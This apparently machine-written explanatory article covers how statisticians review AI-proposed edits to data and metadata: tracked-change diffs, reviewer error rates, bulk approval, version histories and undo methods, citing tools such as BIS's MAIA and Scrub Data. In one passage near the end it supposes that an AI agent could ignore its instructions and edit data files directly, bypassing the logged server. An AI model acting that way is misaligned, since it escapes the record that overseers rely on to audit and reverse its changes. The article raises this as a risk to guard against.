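# Human review of AI-edited data: tracked changes, revert options and validation before ingestion

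## What machine edits are and what a reviewer does

Statistical offices and central banks check and correct the data they collect before they publish figures. Software has long done part of this work. Some institutions now also use AI models to propose corrections, and a statistician decides whether each one enters the database.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, publishes time series on credit, property prices and exchange rates. Each series comes with short notes, one of which describes how the BIS compiled it. *Enhancing metadata with generative AI* (Bogdanova, Erdem and colleagues, 2024) describes an application that sends such notes to a language model, together with the BIS's editing rules and the exact names of its member central banks. The model rewrites the note, and a statistician accepts the new wording, restores the old wording or types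 something else. The application then writes a new file for the BIS's systems to check and load. Most of the corrections are small. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) lists capital letters, the spelling of institution names, formatting and grammar. Automating them is meant to save time, since a statistician may need several minutes to check a single note by hand, but it saves very little if reviewing each rewritten note also takes several minutes.

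Notes of this kind are metadata, the text and codes that describe what a figure measures, how an office compiled it and where it comes from. A machine edit is any change to a stored value, code or text that software proposes or makes, whether the software is an AI model or a much older program. The BIS application reads and writes SDMX, the international standard format that statistical bodies use to exchange data and metadata. Ingestion means loading a file into the database an office uses to produce or publish its statistics.

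Organisations vary widely in how much they use AI for this work. Choi and colleagues report a 2024 survey of 41 national and international organisations, in which 46% were using or trying out AI for data processing, which includes correction and coding. Much of that figure probably reflects organisations that were only trying it out. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) still describes AI in British official statistics as used mainly for research, testing and administrative support. The US Census Bureau has gone further. According to Gerard's *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI — Carefully* (2026), it uses language models to code people's written descriptions of their industry and occupation, and so sends about 500,000 fewer cases a year to clerks. Somebody then has to decide which of the remaining cases need a person. Lynda Laughlin, who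 heads the bureau's industry and occupation branch, said at the event Gerard covers that agencies must know where a model's errors concentrate and how they affect the published statistics.

### Finding, locating and changing an error

Statisticians call the checking and correcting of collected data "statistical data editing". de Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus (2011), in *The editing of statistical data*, divide it into three steps: detect that something is wrong, locate the wrong value, and replace it. Detection is the easiest to automate. An office writes down validation rules, which are conditions that data must satisfy, and a program reports every record that breaks one. A typical rule for business data is

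Profit = Turnover − Total costs.

Suppose a firm reports a turnover of 500, total costs of 400 and a profit of 10. This breaks the rule that profit equals turnover minus total costs, but any of the three figures could be wrong. Changing the profit to 100, the turnover to 410 or the total costs to 490 would satisfy the rule. A further rule can narrow the choice. If the firm also reports employee costs of 250 and other costs of 150, these add up to the reported total of 400, and changing the total would break that sum.

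Two candidates remain, profit and turnover. The usual principle, which Fellegi and Holt published in 1976, is to change as few values as possible so that the record satisfies every rule. Here the office could change either value alone, so it needs another reason to choose between them, such as a judgement that firms report turnover more reliably than profit. The program then replaces the profit with the value the rule gives. When the rules don't determine a value, the program has to estimate one from a statistical model or copy it from a similar record, which statisticians call imputation.

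Some rules are less strict than this one and only mark a value as suspicious, for instance when a firm's turnover per employee is more than ten times last year's. A person may check the figure and find that it is right.

Until about the 1970s, specialists did nearly all of this by hand, record by record, and they did not always improve the data. In *An overview of statistical data editing*, de Waal (2008) uses the term "creative editing" for work in which editors replace values that are unlikely but correct. Human reviewers can therefore damage good data too. Language models add a further difficulty: a reviewer can work out from the rules why the program changed the firm's profit, but when a model rewrites a note, there is often no such explanation to recover, and the reviewer has to judge the result as it stands.

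### Numbers, codes and text

How easily a reviewer notices an error depends on what kind of thing the software changed.

Numbers are the easiest data to check, because they are related arithmetically. If a firm reports in euros when the form asks for thousands of euros, its figure is a thousand times too large, and a comparison with last year's figure immediately reveals the error. But de Waal points out that a record can satisfy every rule and still contain errors. The firm would pass with a turnover of 410 even if that figure were wrong. Small random errors tend to cancel out when an office adds up many records. Offices therefore use selective editing, sending to human review only the records whose possible errors would most affect the published figures.

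Classification codes are harder to check. A person writes "brain surgeon" on a census form, and a coder or a program turns the words into a number from an official list of occupations. A simple rule can test whether the number is on the list, but not whether it is the right one for this answer. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, finds it hard even to define the right code. If a dentist writes "brain surgeon", the correct code is the one for brain surgeons, because coding starts from the answer as given. Many answers fit more than one code, and experts disagree about them, so an evaluation may have to define the "true" code as the one that most of three or more experts choose.

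Some coding errors also matter more than others. In a six-digit industry code, a mistake in the last digit does not affect tables that use only the first five, while a mistake in the first digit can classify a factory under mining. Many errors cancel out in overall tables, much as numerical errors do. But they do not cancel out when a researcher studying lung disease uses the codes to select miners and stone-cutters from a census file. The sample will include some people with other jobs and leave out some miners.

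Descriptive text has neither sums nor a list of permitted values. Suppose a note reads "series excludes credit unions before 2015", and a model told to tidy the grammar returns "The series excludes credit unions from 2015", which is well formed but says the opposite. No figure has changed, but a user who sees credit jump in 2015 will draw the wrong conclusion about why. Bogdanova and colleagues name hallucination, a model's production of false content, as a particular risk for metadata, and add that metadata usually get less quality control than the data they describe. A mistake in text can also affect more than a single series. The Australian Bureau of Statistics used language models to draft descriptions for its updated occupation codes, which human experts then reviewed. Choi and colleagues estimate that this could save over 1,600 working hours. An error missed in such a description could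 affect every answer that coders later classified with its help.

### The path of a file

*Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025) is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE)'s standard account of how offices produce statistics. It separates "review and validate", which locates possible errors without changing the data, from "edit and impute", which changes the data, writes the new values back and flags them. A language model that returns a rewritten note does both at once, so the statistician may get a correction without being told what was wrong.

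The first thing that can go wrong with the credit-union note is that nobody kept the original. De Waal describes an older form of this problem, in which specialists corrected paper questionnaires as they typed them in and left no raw data for later analysis. Without the original, an office cannot produce a diff, which shows the differences between the versions before and after an edit. It also cannot revert the edit, which means undoing it and restoring the earlier version.

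The model then edits the text. It may make a wrong change, as it did here, make one that nobody asked for, or overlook a fault. The diff shows the old wording against the new. In this note, the only dangerous change is from "before" to "from", which in a longer text could sit among a dozen harmless comma changes. A fault that the model overlooked produces no marked change, so a reviewer who reads only the marked passages will probably miss it too.

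The statistician now accepts the edit, reverts it or types a third version. The diff doesn't show which sentence about credit unions is true, and both are possible. To find out, the statistician has to open the source, for example the national central bank's description of its coverage. A reviewer who does not do this is only proofreading. Typing a third version carries another risk, because it is a new human edit and there may be nobody else to check it.

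Automatic checks come after the decision. They can confirm that the file has the right structure and that the note is present and not too long. The false note passes all of these checks, so passing them is not evidence that the content is correct. At ingestion, someone may load an outdated version of the file or attach the note to the wrong series, so UNECE includes a final check that the necessary metadata are in place. To answer later questions, the office needs provenance, the record of where a value came from and every step that changed it. The later version of the BIS application, documented on the page *SDMX Metadata AI Assistant (MAIA)*, saves a log of each run.

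Before publication, statisticians compare the results with earlier periods and with other sources. This comparison is good at catching odd numbers but often misses odd sentences. After publication, the office can retract a product, but it cannot change the copies of the series already in users' spreadsheets.

UNECE allows offices to repeat, reorder or skip steps in its model. Formal approval between steps is mostly implicit in the model, and each organisation decides how to carry it out. "Approved by a statistician" can therefore mean very different amounts of work.

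### Four outcomes of a review

Lyberg distinguishes two ways of checking a code. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's answer and decides whether to change it. In independent verification, at least one other person codes the same item without seeing the first answer, and somebody then compares the results and chooses the final code using a rule such as majority vote. Independent verification costs more because people do the work at least twice, but the first answer cannot influence the second.

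Someone who looks at a machine edit and clicks "accept" or "revert" is a dependent verifier. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) make this connection in *Bias in the Loop* and apply the older survey research to AI suggestions. An office could check AI-assigned codes independently by having a clerk code a sample of answers without seeing the AI's codes. This is harder with descriptive text, because two good rewrites of the same note will seldom match word for word.

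Beck and colleagues sort a reviewer's decisions into four outcomes. The numbers below are invented and describe one reviewer and 100 machine edits.

| | Edit is right | Edit is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 86 | 6 (undercorrection) | 92 |
| Reviewer rejects or changes | 4 (overcorrection) | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Undercorrection is accepting a wrong suggestion, and its rate is the share of wrong edits that the reviewer accepts, here 6/10 or 60%. The detection rate is the remaining 4/10, or 40%. Overcorrection is rejecting or changing a correct suggestion, and its rate is the share of correct edits that the reviewer rejects or changes, here 4/90 or about 4%. A rejection counts as a detection even if the reviewer then enters another wrong value. The table excludes errors that the software missed, because it proposed no edits for them.

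This reviewer decided correctly on 90 of the 100 edits, but so would someone who accepted them all without reading them. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a review when most edits are right, and the rates for right and wrong edits have to be kept separate. Rejecting a correct comma also does little harm, while accepting the false sentence about credit unions may do a lot.

A low detection rate may reflect automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The reviewer may also have had no access to the source, too little time, or too little knowledge of the subject. Beck and colleagues also discuss the opposite tendency, distrust of algorithms, which would probably show up as overcorrection.

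In daily work an office sees only the right-hand column of the table. It knows that the reviewer accepted 92 edits and rejected 8, but that result could come from a careful person checking a good model or a careless person checking a worse one. To tell whether the review was a real check, somebody has to know which edits were wrong. Statistical offices have had expert coders recheck material that their verifiers had already passed, and researchers have run experiments in which they chose the errors themselves. A tester can also put known mistakes, called planted errors, among the items under review and count how many the reviewer catches. Production records provide evidence on a related question, which is how far the published figures move when people correct the data behind them.

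## How review tools display machine edits

Most public information about these tools comes from their own documentation, though a few research groups have run small user studies of similar tools. The documentation describes features such as revert buttons, but it isn't evidence of how well reviewers use them, including whether they notice which sentences need reverting.

### The BIS editor, step by step

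The BIS first called its application the Metadata AI Editor and later released it as MAIA, the SDMX Metadata AI Assistant. A statistician first uploads an SDMX file with the time series and their notes, along with a data structure definition. The definition lists the dimensions that identify a series, such as country and frequency, and the attributes that describe it. MAIA uses the definition to match each note to its place. The statistician then picks one attribute to edit, such as the title, methodology or compilation note.

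The next choice is the assistant, which in OpenAI's terms meant a language model together with standing instructions and reference files. Bogdanova and colleagues keep the BIS's rules and the central banks' names in these files, so that the model can look up a name instead of guessing it. This should prevent some misspelt institution names, but it doesn't help with facts that are not in the files. Other teams can connect their own assistant by entering its ID. The instructions can also cover more than tidying. *SDMX Metadata AI Assistant (MAIA)* lists shortening a text to fit SDMX's character limits as one use, which is riskier than correcting commas because the model has to choose what to leave out.

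When the model has finished, a second screen shows the new texts grouped by time series, with additions in green and deletions in red. The statistician accepts, reverts or rewrites each changed item, and MAIA then writes the new SDMX file. The run log, a JSON file, includes the time, the model and how long the processing took. The documentation does not list the reviewer's name or decisions among the log's contents, so someone reading the log later may be able to see what the model changed but not whether anyone reviewed it.

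The BIS has not published any measurement of how often its statisticians catch a wrong edit, so outsiders can't tell how well the tool works in practice. The only related figure Bogdanova and colleagues give is the "several minutes" it can take to check one note by hand. The slides they presented in August 2024 contain no results on accuracy or time saved.

The documented workflow also depends on a service that no longer exists. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the company shut down the Assistants interface on 26 August 2026 and replaced it with the Responses API. To keep MAIA running, the BIS would have had to rebuild that part of it. An office could also lose its house rules in the shutdown, since MAIA's users write their instructions on OpenAI's platform. *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes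 a user's attempt to retrieve an assistant's stored instructions, which returned only a "not found" error. The migration guide suggests converting old assistants into reusable "prompts", but OpenAI has set a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for those too, and now advises customers to keep the text in their own application code.

If an office loses the rules it gave a model, nobody can later establish whether the model changed a word because the office told it to. An editor for geographic metadata, tested at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, avoids this problem by keeping its prompts in readable files with version numbers, according to OSGeo, a foundation for open-source mapping software. OSGeo says the editor calls the language model only when the user asks, and a person validates the result before export. Its evaluation so far covers only the Centre's own metadata.

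Other tools in official statistics are at an earlier stage. Choi and colleagues describe the UNECE project on generative AI, which collects applications from statistical organisations in a shared repository. A separate European project built three prototypes at a two-day hackathon in Lisbon in June 2025. In *WP12 LLM prototype A*, Engdahl (2026) describes one that summarises reports and adds metadata tags, one that extracts figures such as revenue and number of employees from company reports, and one that classifies web pages. The teams had no time for formal evaluation, and Engdahl states that the prototypes are demonstrators, not production systems. An office can learn from them which tasks are feasible, but very little about how to check the output.

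### How software computes a text diff

MAIA's green and red marks come from a comparison of two texts. A common method is to find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. The software leaves these words unmarked, then marks the remaining words of the old text as deletions and the remaining words of the new text as additions.

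Take the note on credit unions again. The old version is "series excludes credit unions before 2015", and the model's version is "The series excludes credit unions from 2015". To compare them, a program fills in a table in which each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence up to that point. Call this length L(i, j) for the first i words of the old text and the first j words of the new one. It is zero when either text is empty, and otherwise

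L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if word i of the old text equals word j of the new text,

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1) if the words differ.

| | The | series | excludes | credit | unions | from | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| series | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| excludes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| credit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| unions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
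| before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2015 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The bottom right cell gives the answer, five words. The program then works backwards from that cell to find which five they are: "series", "excludes", "credit", "unions" and "2015". The old text has six words, so there is one deletion. The new text has seven, so there are two additions. With additions in bold and deletions struck through, the reviewer sees:

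**The** series excludes credit unions ~~before~~ **from** 2015

The algorithm finds the smallest possible word-by-word diff. But it only tests whether words are identical, so "The" and "from" get the same mark, although the first change is harmless and the second reverses the meaning of the note. A tool could add a warning when an edit touches a number, a date, a negation or a word like "before" or "excluding", but MAIA's documentation describes only the two colours.

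If a model was asked only to tidy the grammar, a reviewer can reject an edit that changes the meaning without knowing which version is true. Comparing the edit with the old wording is enough to show the change. If the model was also asked to correct facts, the reviewer needs the source.

Diffs become less useful when the model moves text. A common subsequence has to keep the original order, so if the model moves a sentence from the end of a note to the beginning, the program marks it as deleted in one place and added in the other. If the model also changed a date in that sentence, the diff doesn't mark the date separately, and the reviewer has to compare the two copies by eye. After a thorough rewrite, so much of the note is red and green that reading both versions in full is probably easier. An office that wants useful diffs therefore has a reason to tell the model to change as little as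 possible.

For prose, it is usually better to compare words than characters. If an edit replaces "before" with "from", a program that compares characters matches the "f" and "r" in both words and displays the change as a jumble of fragments. Comparing characters is often better for codes, where only one digit may change.

### How software compares tables

Rows in a table have no natural reading order, so a naive comparison is unreliable. In the following invented example, a program has corrected one firm's turnover and also sorted the table by size.

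| Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm A, 120 | Firm C, 95 |
| 2 | Firm B, 340 | Firm A, 120 |
| 3 | Firm C, 95 | Firm B, 430 |

After the rows are sorted, a comparison by position marks every row as changed, even though only Firm B's figure has changed, from 340 to 430. The reviewer should check whether somebody swapped two digits. With 10,000 firms, a single sort could produce thousands of false differences and hide the real one.

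The remedy is to match rows by a key, which is a value or combination of values that identifies each record. Here the key is the firm's name, though a real office would use a registration number. In SDMX, the dimensions in the structure definition identify a series, and those dimensions plus the period identify a single figure. The program pairs the rows, compares them column by column, and reports each changed cell with its old and new values. It lists a row as deleted if its key exists only in the old table, and as added if its key exists only in the new one.

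Matching records by key fails if the machine edits the key. If it corrects a firm's registration number, the diff shows one firm deleted and another added, with no link between them. Duplicate keys are also a problem because the program can't determine which records to pair. Formatting can create false differences too. The values 3.1 and 3.10 are equal as numbers but differ as text, so a program should convert values to a common form before comparing them.

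A tool can record each change as it happens instead of reconstructing the changes afterwards. *Dango* (2025), by Chen, Case and colleagues, presents a research tool for cleaning tables that does this. When a user changes a cell from 0 to 3370, Dango stores the row number, the column letter, the old value and the new value. If the user edits a whole column, it merges the separate entries into one. This log captures intermediate steps that a comparison of the first and last versions would miss. But it identifies cells by position, so a reviewer who reads "row 5" after a later sort may look at the wrong record. For statistical production, the log should also hold each record's key.

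### Approving one change or many

In MAIA, the statistician accepts or reverts a whole metadata item rather than each change within it. Suppose the model corrects four commas in a note but also wrongly changes "before" to "from". Reverting the item undoes the four good corrections. To keep them, the statistician has to fix the sentence by hand, which takes longer than accepting the item. A word processor that tracks changes lets the author accept each comma separately, but then a note with five changes requires five decisions.

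Many decisions in a large file are repetitive. If forty series share one note, a screen grouped by time series may show the same edit forty times, and the reviewer will probably have stopped reading by the fortieth. Grouping changes by cause would let the reviewer decide once.

Developers who need more training data for a text classifier sometimes alter existing texts automatically, for instance by deleting words or swapping in synonyms, and keep the original labels. Sometimes the alteration makes the label wrong. In one example, a negative film review that "ends up being surprisingly dull" became "up being surprising" after word deletion, but was still labelled negative. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2024) tested Inspector, a tool that groups such texts by the alteration that produced them, so that a user who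 trusts one kind of alteration can approve the whole group at once. Inspector also displays scores for grammar and fluency, and a label suggested by a language model.

Fifteen computer science students used Inspector on one set of texts and a stripped-down version on another, with up to 20 minutes for each. One set contained film reviews and the other tweets that might be hate speech. With Inspector, participants identified an average of 277 film reviews as correctly labelled, compared with 82 without it. For the tweets, the averages were 259 and 63. Accuracy, measured against labels that one of the researchers assigned, went from 88% to 85.3% on the reviews and from 89.1% to 90.0% on the tweets. Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

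Participants worked three to four times as fast with Inspector at about the same accuracy, which is a good result for assembling training data but would be less acceptable for a statistical database. If those accuracy rates hold for the film reviews that participants approved, they let through about 10 wrong labels without Inspector and about 41 with it. A study of fifteen people is also too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. Because the full version added the grouping, the scores and the model's assessment together, the study can't show how much of the speed came from grouping.

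Eleven of the fifteen participants approved texts in bulk, doing so for about five groups each on average. One described checking some entries by hand and then approving the whole group if most of them were right. This is sensible for training data, but the reviewer knowingly accepts a minority of errors. Checking a few examples is also a weak test. If 5% of a group of 200 edits are wrong and the reviewer checks ten edits at random, there is nearly a 60% chance that all ten are correct. Two other participants tried to review the texts one by one, and one of them avoided the groups to judge each text without bias.

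Inspector could form its groups because the software recorded which alteration it had applied to each text. A language model that rewrites a note applies all the house rules in one pass and leaves no such record. An office could run one rule at a time, which costs more, or sort the edits afterwards. A program can do some of this sorting without human judgement by ignoring capitalisation, punctuation and spacing in both versions and checking whether the remaining letters and digits match. If they do, the edit is nearly always cosmetic and a reasonable candidate for bulk approval. A few such edits still matter, because moving a decimal point changes a figure and changing "US" to "us" can change the meaning of a sentence. The credit-union edit would fail this test and go to a person.

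### Showing reasons beside the change

Dango takes grouping a step further by having users review the rule behind the edits instead of each edit. A user demonstrates a change on a table or describes it in words, and a language model writes a short script that makes the change throughout. The user reads an explanation of the script before running it.

Chen and colleagues recruited 38 people at Purdue University, from beginners to experienced programmers, and gave each of them three of seven cleaning tasks, each with a different version of the tool. In version A, the language model wrote a free-form summary of what its script did. Version B replaced the summary with a numbered explanation that the user could edit. Fixed rules translated the script into this explanation, so a command to delete a table always became "Delete the table" followed by the table's name. Version C also showed users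 multiple-choice questions before writing the script, such as what share of missing values should count as too many.

| | A: model's summary | B: step-by-step explanation | C: steps and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | about 6 min 20 s | about 5 min 10 s | 3 min 30 s |
| Attempts per task | 2.00 | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Participants whose first script was wrong | 57% | 49% | 34% |
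| Average time to fix a wrong script | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 41 s | 2 min 25 s |
| Participants who agreed that the explanation was accurate | 53% | 87% | 92% |
| Confidence in the script, out of 7 | 5.31 | 6.18 | 6.34 |

The drop in repair time between versions A and B is the most relevant result for review tools. A model's summary of its own work is also generated text, and it can be wrong independently of the script. One participant complained that partly wrong summaries looked so much like correct ones that comparing them took a long time. An explanation produced by fixed rules can't differ from the script in this way. However, versions A and B differ both in wording and in whether users can edit a step directly, and the study does not separate the two effects. The questions in version C seem to have helped mainly by preventing wrong scripts, since repairs were only slightly faster than in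 version B.

These results do not give a detection rate, because the researchers counted a new attempt whenever a participant submitted a wrong script or started over, which combines errors that people missed with errors that they noticed. Participants also had a written task describing the result they should get, which a statistician reviewing a machine edit often lacks. Confidence rose from A to C, but the researchers do not report how confident participants were about scripts that turned out to be wrong.

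Dango also draws a diagram of which table came from which, and users can click on any version of a table to open it. For each of the three versions of the tool tested, about two thirds of participants or slightly more found the diagram helpful for checking. All three versions included the diagram, so the experiment can't show whether it improved anyone's work.

Even a clear explanation of a rule doesn't show which rows it will affect. A reviewer may rightly accept the rule "Delete rows with more than 30% missing values", but it may delete the only three firms in a small region. A reviewer who doesn't read the list of deleted rows will miss this.

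### Showing the source beside the change

Some users have asked for a link from each output to the passage it came from. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (Shankar, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for extracting information from large collections of documents with language models. The researchers watched ten people think aloud while using it for about an hour each, mostly on transcripts of medical consultations or presidential debates. They also analysed more than 1,500 runs by users of a public version. Participants gave the tool a median rating of 6.5 out of 7 for ease of use, but they came from an online community for the same group's software, and four had used that software before. The researchers did not measure how many errors participants caught.

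Three of the ten wanted DocWrangler to highlight the source text behind each output. In one case from the study, the model listed "muscle aches" among a patient's symptoms, but the words appeared in the transcript only in the doctor's question. A highlight would have taken the reviewer to the right line, but a reviewer in a hurry could still have taken the matching words as confirmation.

In another transcript, the source itself gave a dose as 200 g, which must have been an error for 200 mg, and the model copied it. Showing the source beside the value lets a reviewer check whether the model copied correctly, so here the reviewer would have seen a match even though the dose was a thousand times too large. A simple plausibility check on the number would have been more useful.

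Several participants invented their own aids. Two added a field in which the model had to give its reasoning. Others turned open questions into categories to see the distribution of answers. One of them, studying trust between doctors and patients, had the model answer true or false for each transcript, and a chart showed "true" for every one. The participant might never have noticed the problem by reading the answers one at a time, because each looked plausible alone. Switching to a five-point scale produced more varied answers. Another participant wanted to see how the distribution changed between runs, in effect a diff of totals instead of individual items. An office that codes occupations with AI could make the same comparison. If the share of answers coded as "manager" doubles after a model update, someone should investigate before approving any individual code.

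### Defaults

A reviewer with a deadline may not reach the end of the list, and the tool's default then determines whether the unread edits enter the database. Suppose 10 of 100 edits are wrong and the reviewer checks the first 70. If the tool applies every change unless someone reverts it, the last 30 go in unread, including about 3 wrong ones. If it keeps the old value unless someone accepts the change, it leaves out those 3 errors along with about 27 good corrections.

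Keeping the old value by default is safer when a wrong edit does more harm than a missed correction, as with a note on what a series covers. For changes to capital letters, accepting the edit by default is defensible. A tool could also refuse to write the new file until a person has decided on every item, although a tired reviewer can still accept edits without checking them properly.

MAIA's documentation lists editing, overwriting and reverting as the reviewer's options, which suggests that an untouched change goes into the new file, but it doesn't state this explicitly. Bogdanova and colleagues mention accepting as a separate action. *The AI Metadata Assistant in the Metadata Editor*, a guide for cataloguers from the vendor Ex Libris, describes similar options in library software, where the model suggests metadata for a book and the cataloguer accepts, corrects or dismisses it. None of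 the user studies of Dango, DocWrangler or Inspector compared one default with another, so an office choosing a default has to judge for itself which mistake would do more harm.

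## How version histories allow an edit to be undone

The revert button in a review tool works until the tool writes the new file. If someone finds a mistake three weeks later, other edits have usually followed it, and what the office can undo depends on what it stored. The evidence comes from published system designs and one documented case, in which two people used an AI agent to clean a large dataset.

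### Three ways to undo an edit

An office can undo an edit by restoring a copy saved before it, applying the opposite change to the current data, or returning to the raw data and replaying every step except the unwanted one. These methods can produce different results.

Suppose two firms report turnovers of 120 and 80, and a third leaves the question blank. A program wrongly changes 120 to 12. It then fills the blank with the mean of the other two figures, (12 + 80) / 2 = 46, and the total comes to 138.

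| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 120 | 80 | missing | none yet |
| After both machine edits | 12 | 80 | 46 | 138 |
| Undo by restoring the first copy | 120 | 80 | missing | none yet |
| Undo by changing Firm A back | 120 | 80 | 46 | 246 |
| Undo by replaying without the bad edit | 120 | 80 | 100 | 300 |

Changing Firm A's figure back repairs only part of the error, because the program calculated Firm C's 46 from the wrong 12. With the correct 120, the mean is 100 and the total is 300, so this repair leaves the total 54 too low. A reviewer would have no particular reason to recheck Firm C, because a turnover of 46 is quite believable. Before reverting an edit, an office therefore has to find the later edits that used its result.

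Restoring a copy avoids this problem but discards all later changes. Here the only loss is one estimate, which the program can recalculate, but in a real file it could be a week of manual corrections. *Leveraging Wikidata's edit history in knowledge graph refinement tasks* (2022) explains that Wikidata, a public database that anyone can edit, offers both options. Restoring an entry cancels every edit since a chosen version, while undoing cancels only the edits the user picks, which need not be consecutive. Either way, Wikidata adds a new version and keeps the cancelled ones in the history.

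To undo an edit, the office needs the old value, and some edits destroy it. *Monitoring data in R with the lumberjack package* (van der Loo, 2020) gives an example from Statistics Netherlands in which a script assumes that negative revenues are sign errors and makes them positive. Once the script has changed −33 to 33, nobody can tell from the data which value the firm reported. The lumberjack package preserves this information by logging each changed cell's old and new values, the record's key, the time and the line of code that made the change.

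A replay needs the rule behind each edit as well as its result. If the log records only that Firm C went from missing to 46, replaying it will write 46 again. *Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes the same fault in online banking. A transfer program reads the sender's balance, does the subtraction outside the database and writes back the result. If the bank later removes an earlier fraudulent transfer and replays the database log, the replay restores the outdated balance.

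Steps can also be missing from the log. OpenRefine, an open-source program for cleaning tables, lets users export their edit history and reuse it on another file. According to *or2yw* (2021), the export leaves out edits to single cells because one-off corrections are of no use on other data. Anyone who rebuilds a dataset from that export loses those corrections.

Replaying also creates values that nobody has reviewed. If a statistician approved 46 for Firm C, that approval doesn't cover 100, so a person should review the new figure.

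### Finding the edits that depend on an earlier one

Ko and colleagues automate the search for dependent steps. For each step n, their system records R(n), the columns it reads, and W(n), the columns it writes. A later step n depends on an earlier step m if

W(m) ∩ (R(n) ∪ W(n)) ≠ ∅,

which means that m wrote to at least one column that n later read or wrote. Dependence also carries over, so if a third step depends on the second and the second on the first, the third depends on the first. In the three-firm example, the first edit writes to the turnover column and the second reads it to calculate the mean. The system would therefore recalculate the mean.

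In the bank example used to explain the system, Alice sends Bob $100, Charlie registers and opens an account, and the bank produces Alice's monthly statement. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the system has to redo the statement but can skip Charlie's registration, which involves different columns. It also redoes the opening of Charlie's account unnecessarily, because the transfer changed a column in the same table. A further analysis by row is meant to reduce such false alarms. In benchmark tests, the selective method was between 10.5 and 693.3 times as fast as replaying everything. A statistical office is usually in less of a hurry than a bank, so it would probably benefit less from the speed than from the list of affected edits, which shows reviewers what to recheck.

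No such list is complete, because people also base decisions on what they see. A statistician who notices that the industry total has fallen to 138 may accept a suspiciously low figure from a fourth firm. If the total later turns out to be wrong, the log won't link the two decisions unless the statistician wrote down the reason.

Edwards and Petricek (2025), in *Baseline*, use the structure of the data to address dependence. Most version-control software compares the states before and after a change, so it can't distinguish moving and renaming a column from deleting one column and adding another. Baseline records the operations and gives every row and field a permanent identifier. The identifiers would also help when a machine edit corrects a firm's registration number, a change that makes one firm look like two in an ordinary diff.

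Baseline tests whether a later operation depends on an earlier one by trying to work out what the later one would have been if the earlier one had never happened. For example, if a user turns a single value into a list and then adds a second item, the second operation depends on the first because the user could not add the item without the list. This test works for structural changes, but it would not catch the error in the three-firm example. If the history records only that someone wrote 46 into Firm C's cell, that operation could be carried out with or without the earlier edit. Edwards and Petricek also acknowledge that there is no objective test of whether their rules preserve what a user intended, and that their implementation is incomplete.

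### Scrub Data

*Scrub Data* (2026) describes a tool that stores an AI agent's work in a form that people can replay. The agent may not touch the data files directly. For each change, it writes a Python script and submits it to a server, which runs the script on the current version of the dataset. If the script finishes without an error and all the expected output files exist, the server saves the result as a new version.

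The versions form a graph in which each node is a version, starting with the raw data, and each edge is a script that read one version and produced the next. The graph is append-only, so later steps add versions but never alter old ones. To save space, a new version stores only the files that changed and refers to existing copies of the others. With each script, the server keeps the user's original request, the user's name and a list of the affected files.

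A pointer marks the current version. The undo command moves the pointer back one version without deleting anything, which amounts to restoring a saved copy. If the user then makes a different change, the graph branches. To drop the first edit in the three-firm example but keep the second, a user would have to return to the raw data and resubmit the second script, which would then calculate the correct mean of 100. No standard command does this automatically.

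The developers used the tool in March 2026 to build MoveBench, a dataset for testing predictions of where animals will go. Their agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4. They began with 89 million GPS points from 234 studies. Thinning the data to about one point per hour left 14 million. They then limited each animal to two years of data and each study to a random sample of fifteen animals, which left 5.9 million. Finally, they reviewed each study on a map the agent had built, removed animals with abnormal tracks and kept at most six animals per study. The resulting dataset, which took two curators three days to produce, has 2.6 million points from 807 animals in 147 studies.

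In the last stage, they had the agent add buttons for common operations. Each change made on screen opened a confirmation box with a summary of the change and fields for a user name and a reason. Changes requested in the terminal skipped this box, though in the published conversation the agent asked whose name to record.

That conversation also shows why a stored script is more useful than a stored request, since the script specifies the exact rule. The curator asked for one point per hour, which could have meant any of several rules. The agent first proposed keeping points at least 60 minutes apart, and the curator wanted a tolerance of 30 minutes. The final script considers points between 30 and 90 minutes after the last one it kept, and keeps the one closest to 60.

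Anyone can also check the script for faults. The curator told the agent to keep only GPS rows, and the published script does so by checking a column that names the sensor. If a file has no such column, the script discards every row in it. Its summary lists the files it left empty, so an attentive reviewer could have noticed the problem. The developers don't report whether any study lost its data this way.

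Another published script, which chooses animals at random, handles dependence on earlier changes well. It stores the names of the chosen animals, so running it again gives the same selection. If an earlier change has removed one of those animals, the script stops with an error.

The case shows that two people can process a large dataset this way and keep a record of it. Nobody measured how many errors the curators missed, so the detection rate is unknown. The three days are also hard to judge because the process wasn't compared with another way of working. Most of the reduction came from deliberate sampling, which is a different task from deciding whether a firm's turnover should be 120 or 12.

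The tool also cannot guarantee that an agent will use the server. Users put their raw data in a folder inside the same project where they start the agent, and the agent receives written instructions for submitting changes. An agent that ignored them could edit the files directly, leaving no record in the graph. The developers had not seen this happen, but they recommend using the tool only on data with a secure backup. An office could also deny the agent's account permission to write to the data folder.

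### Changes that an undo button misses

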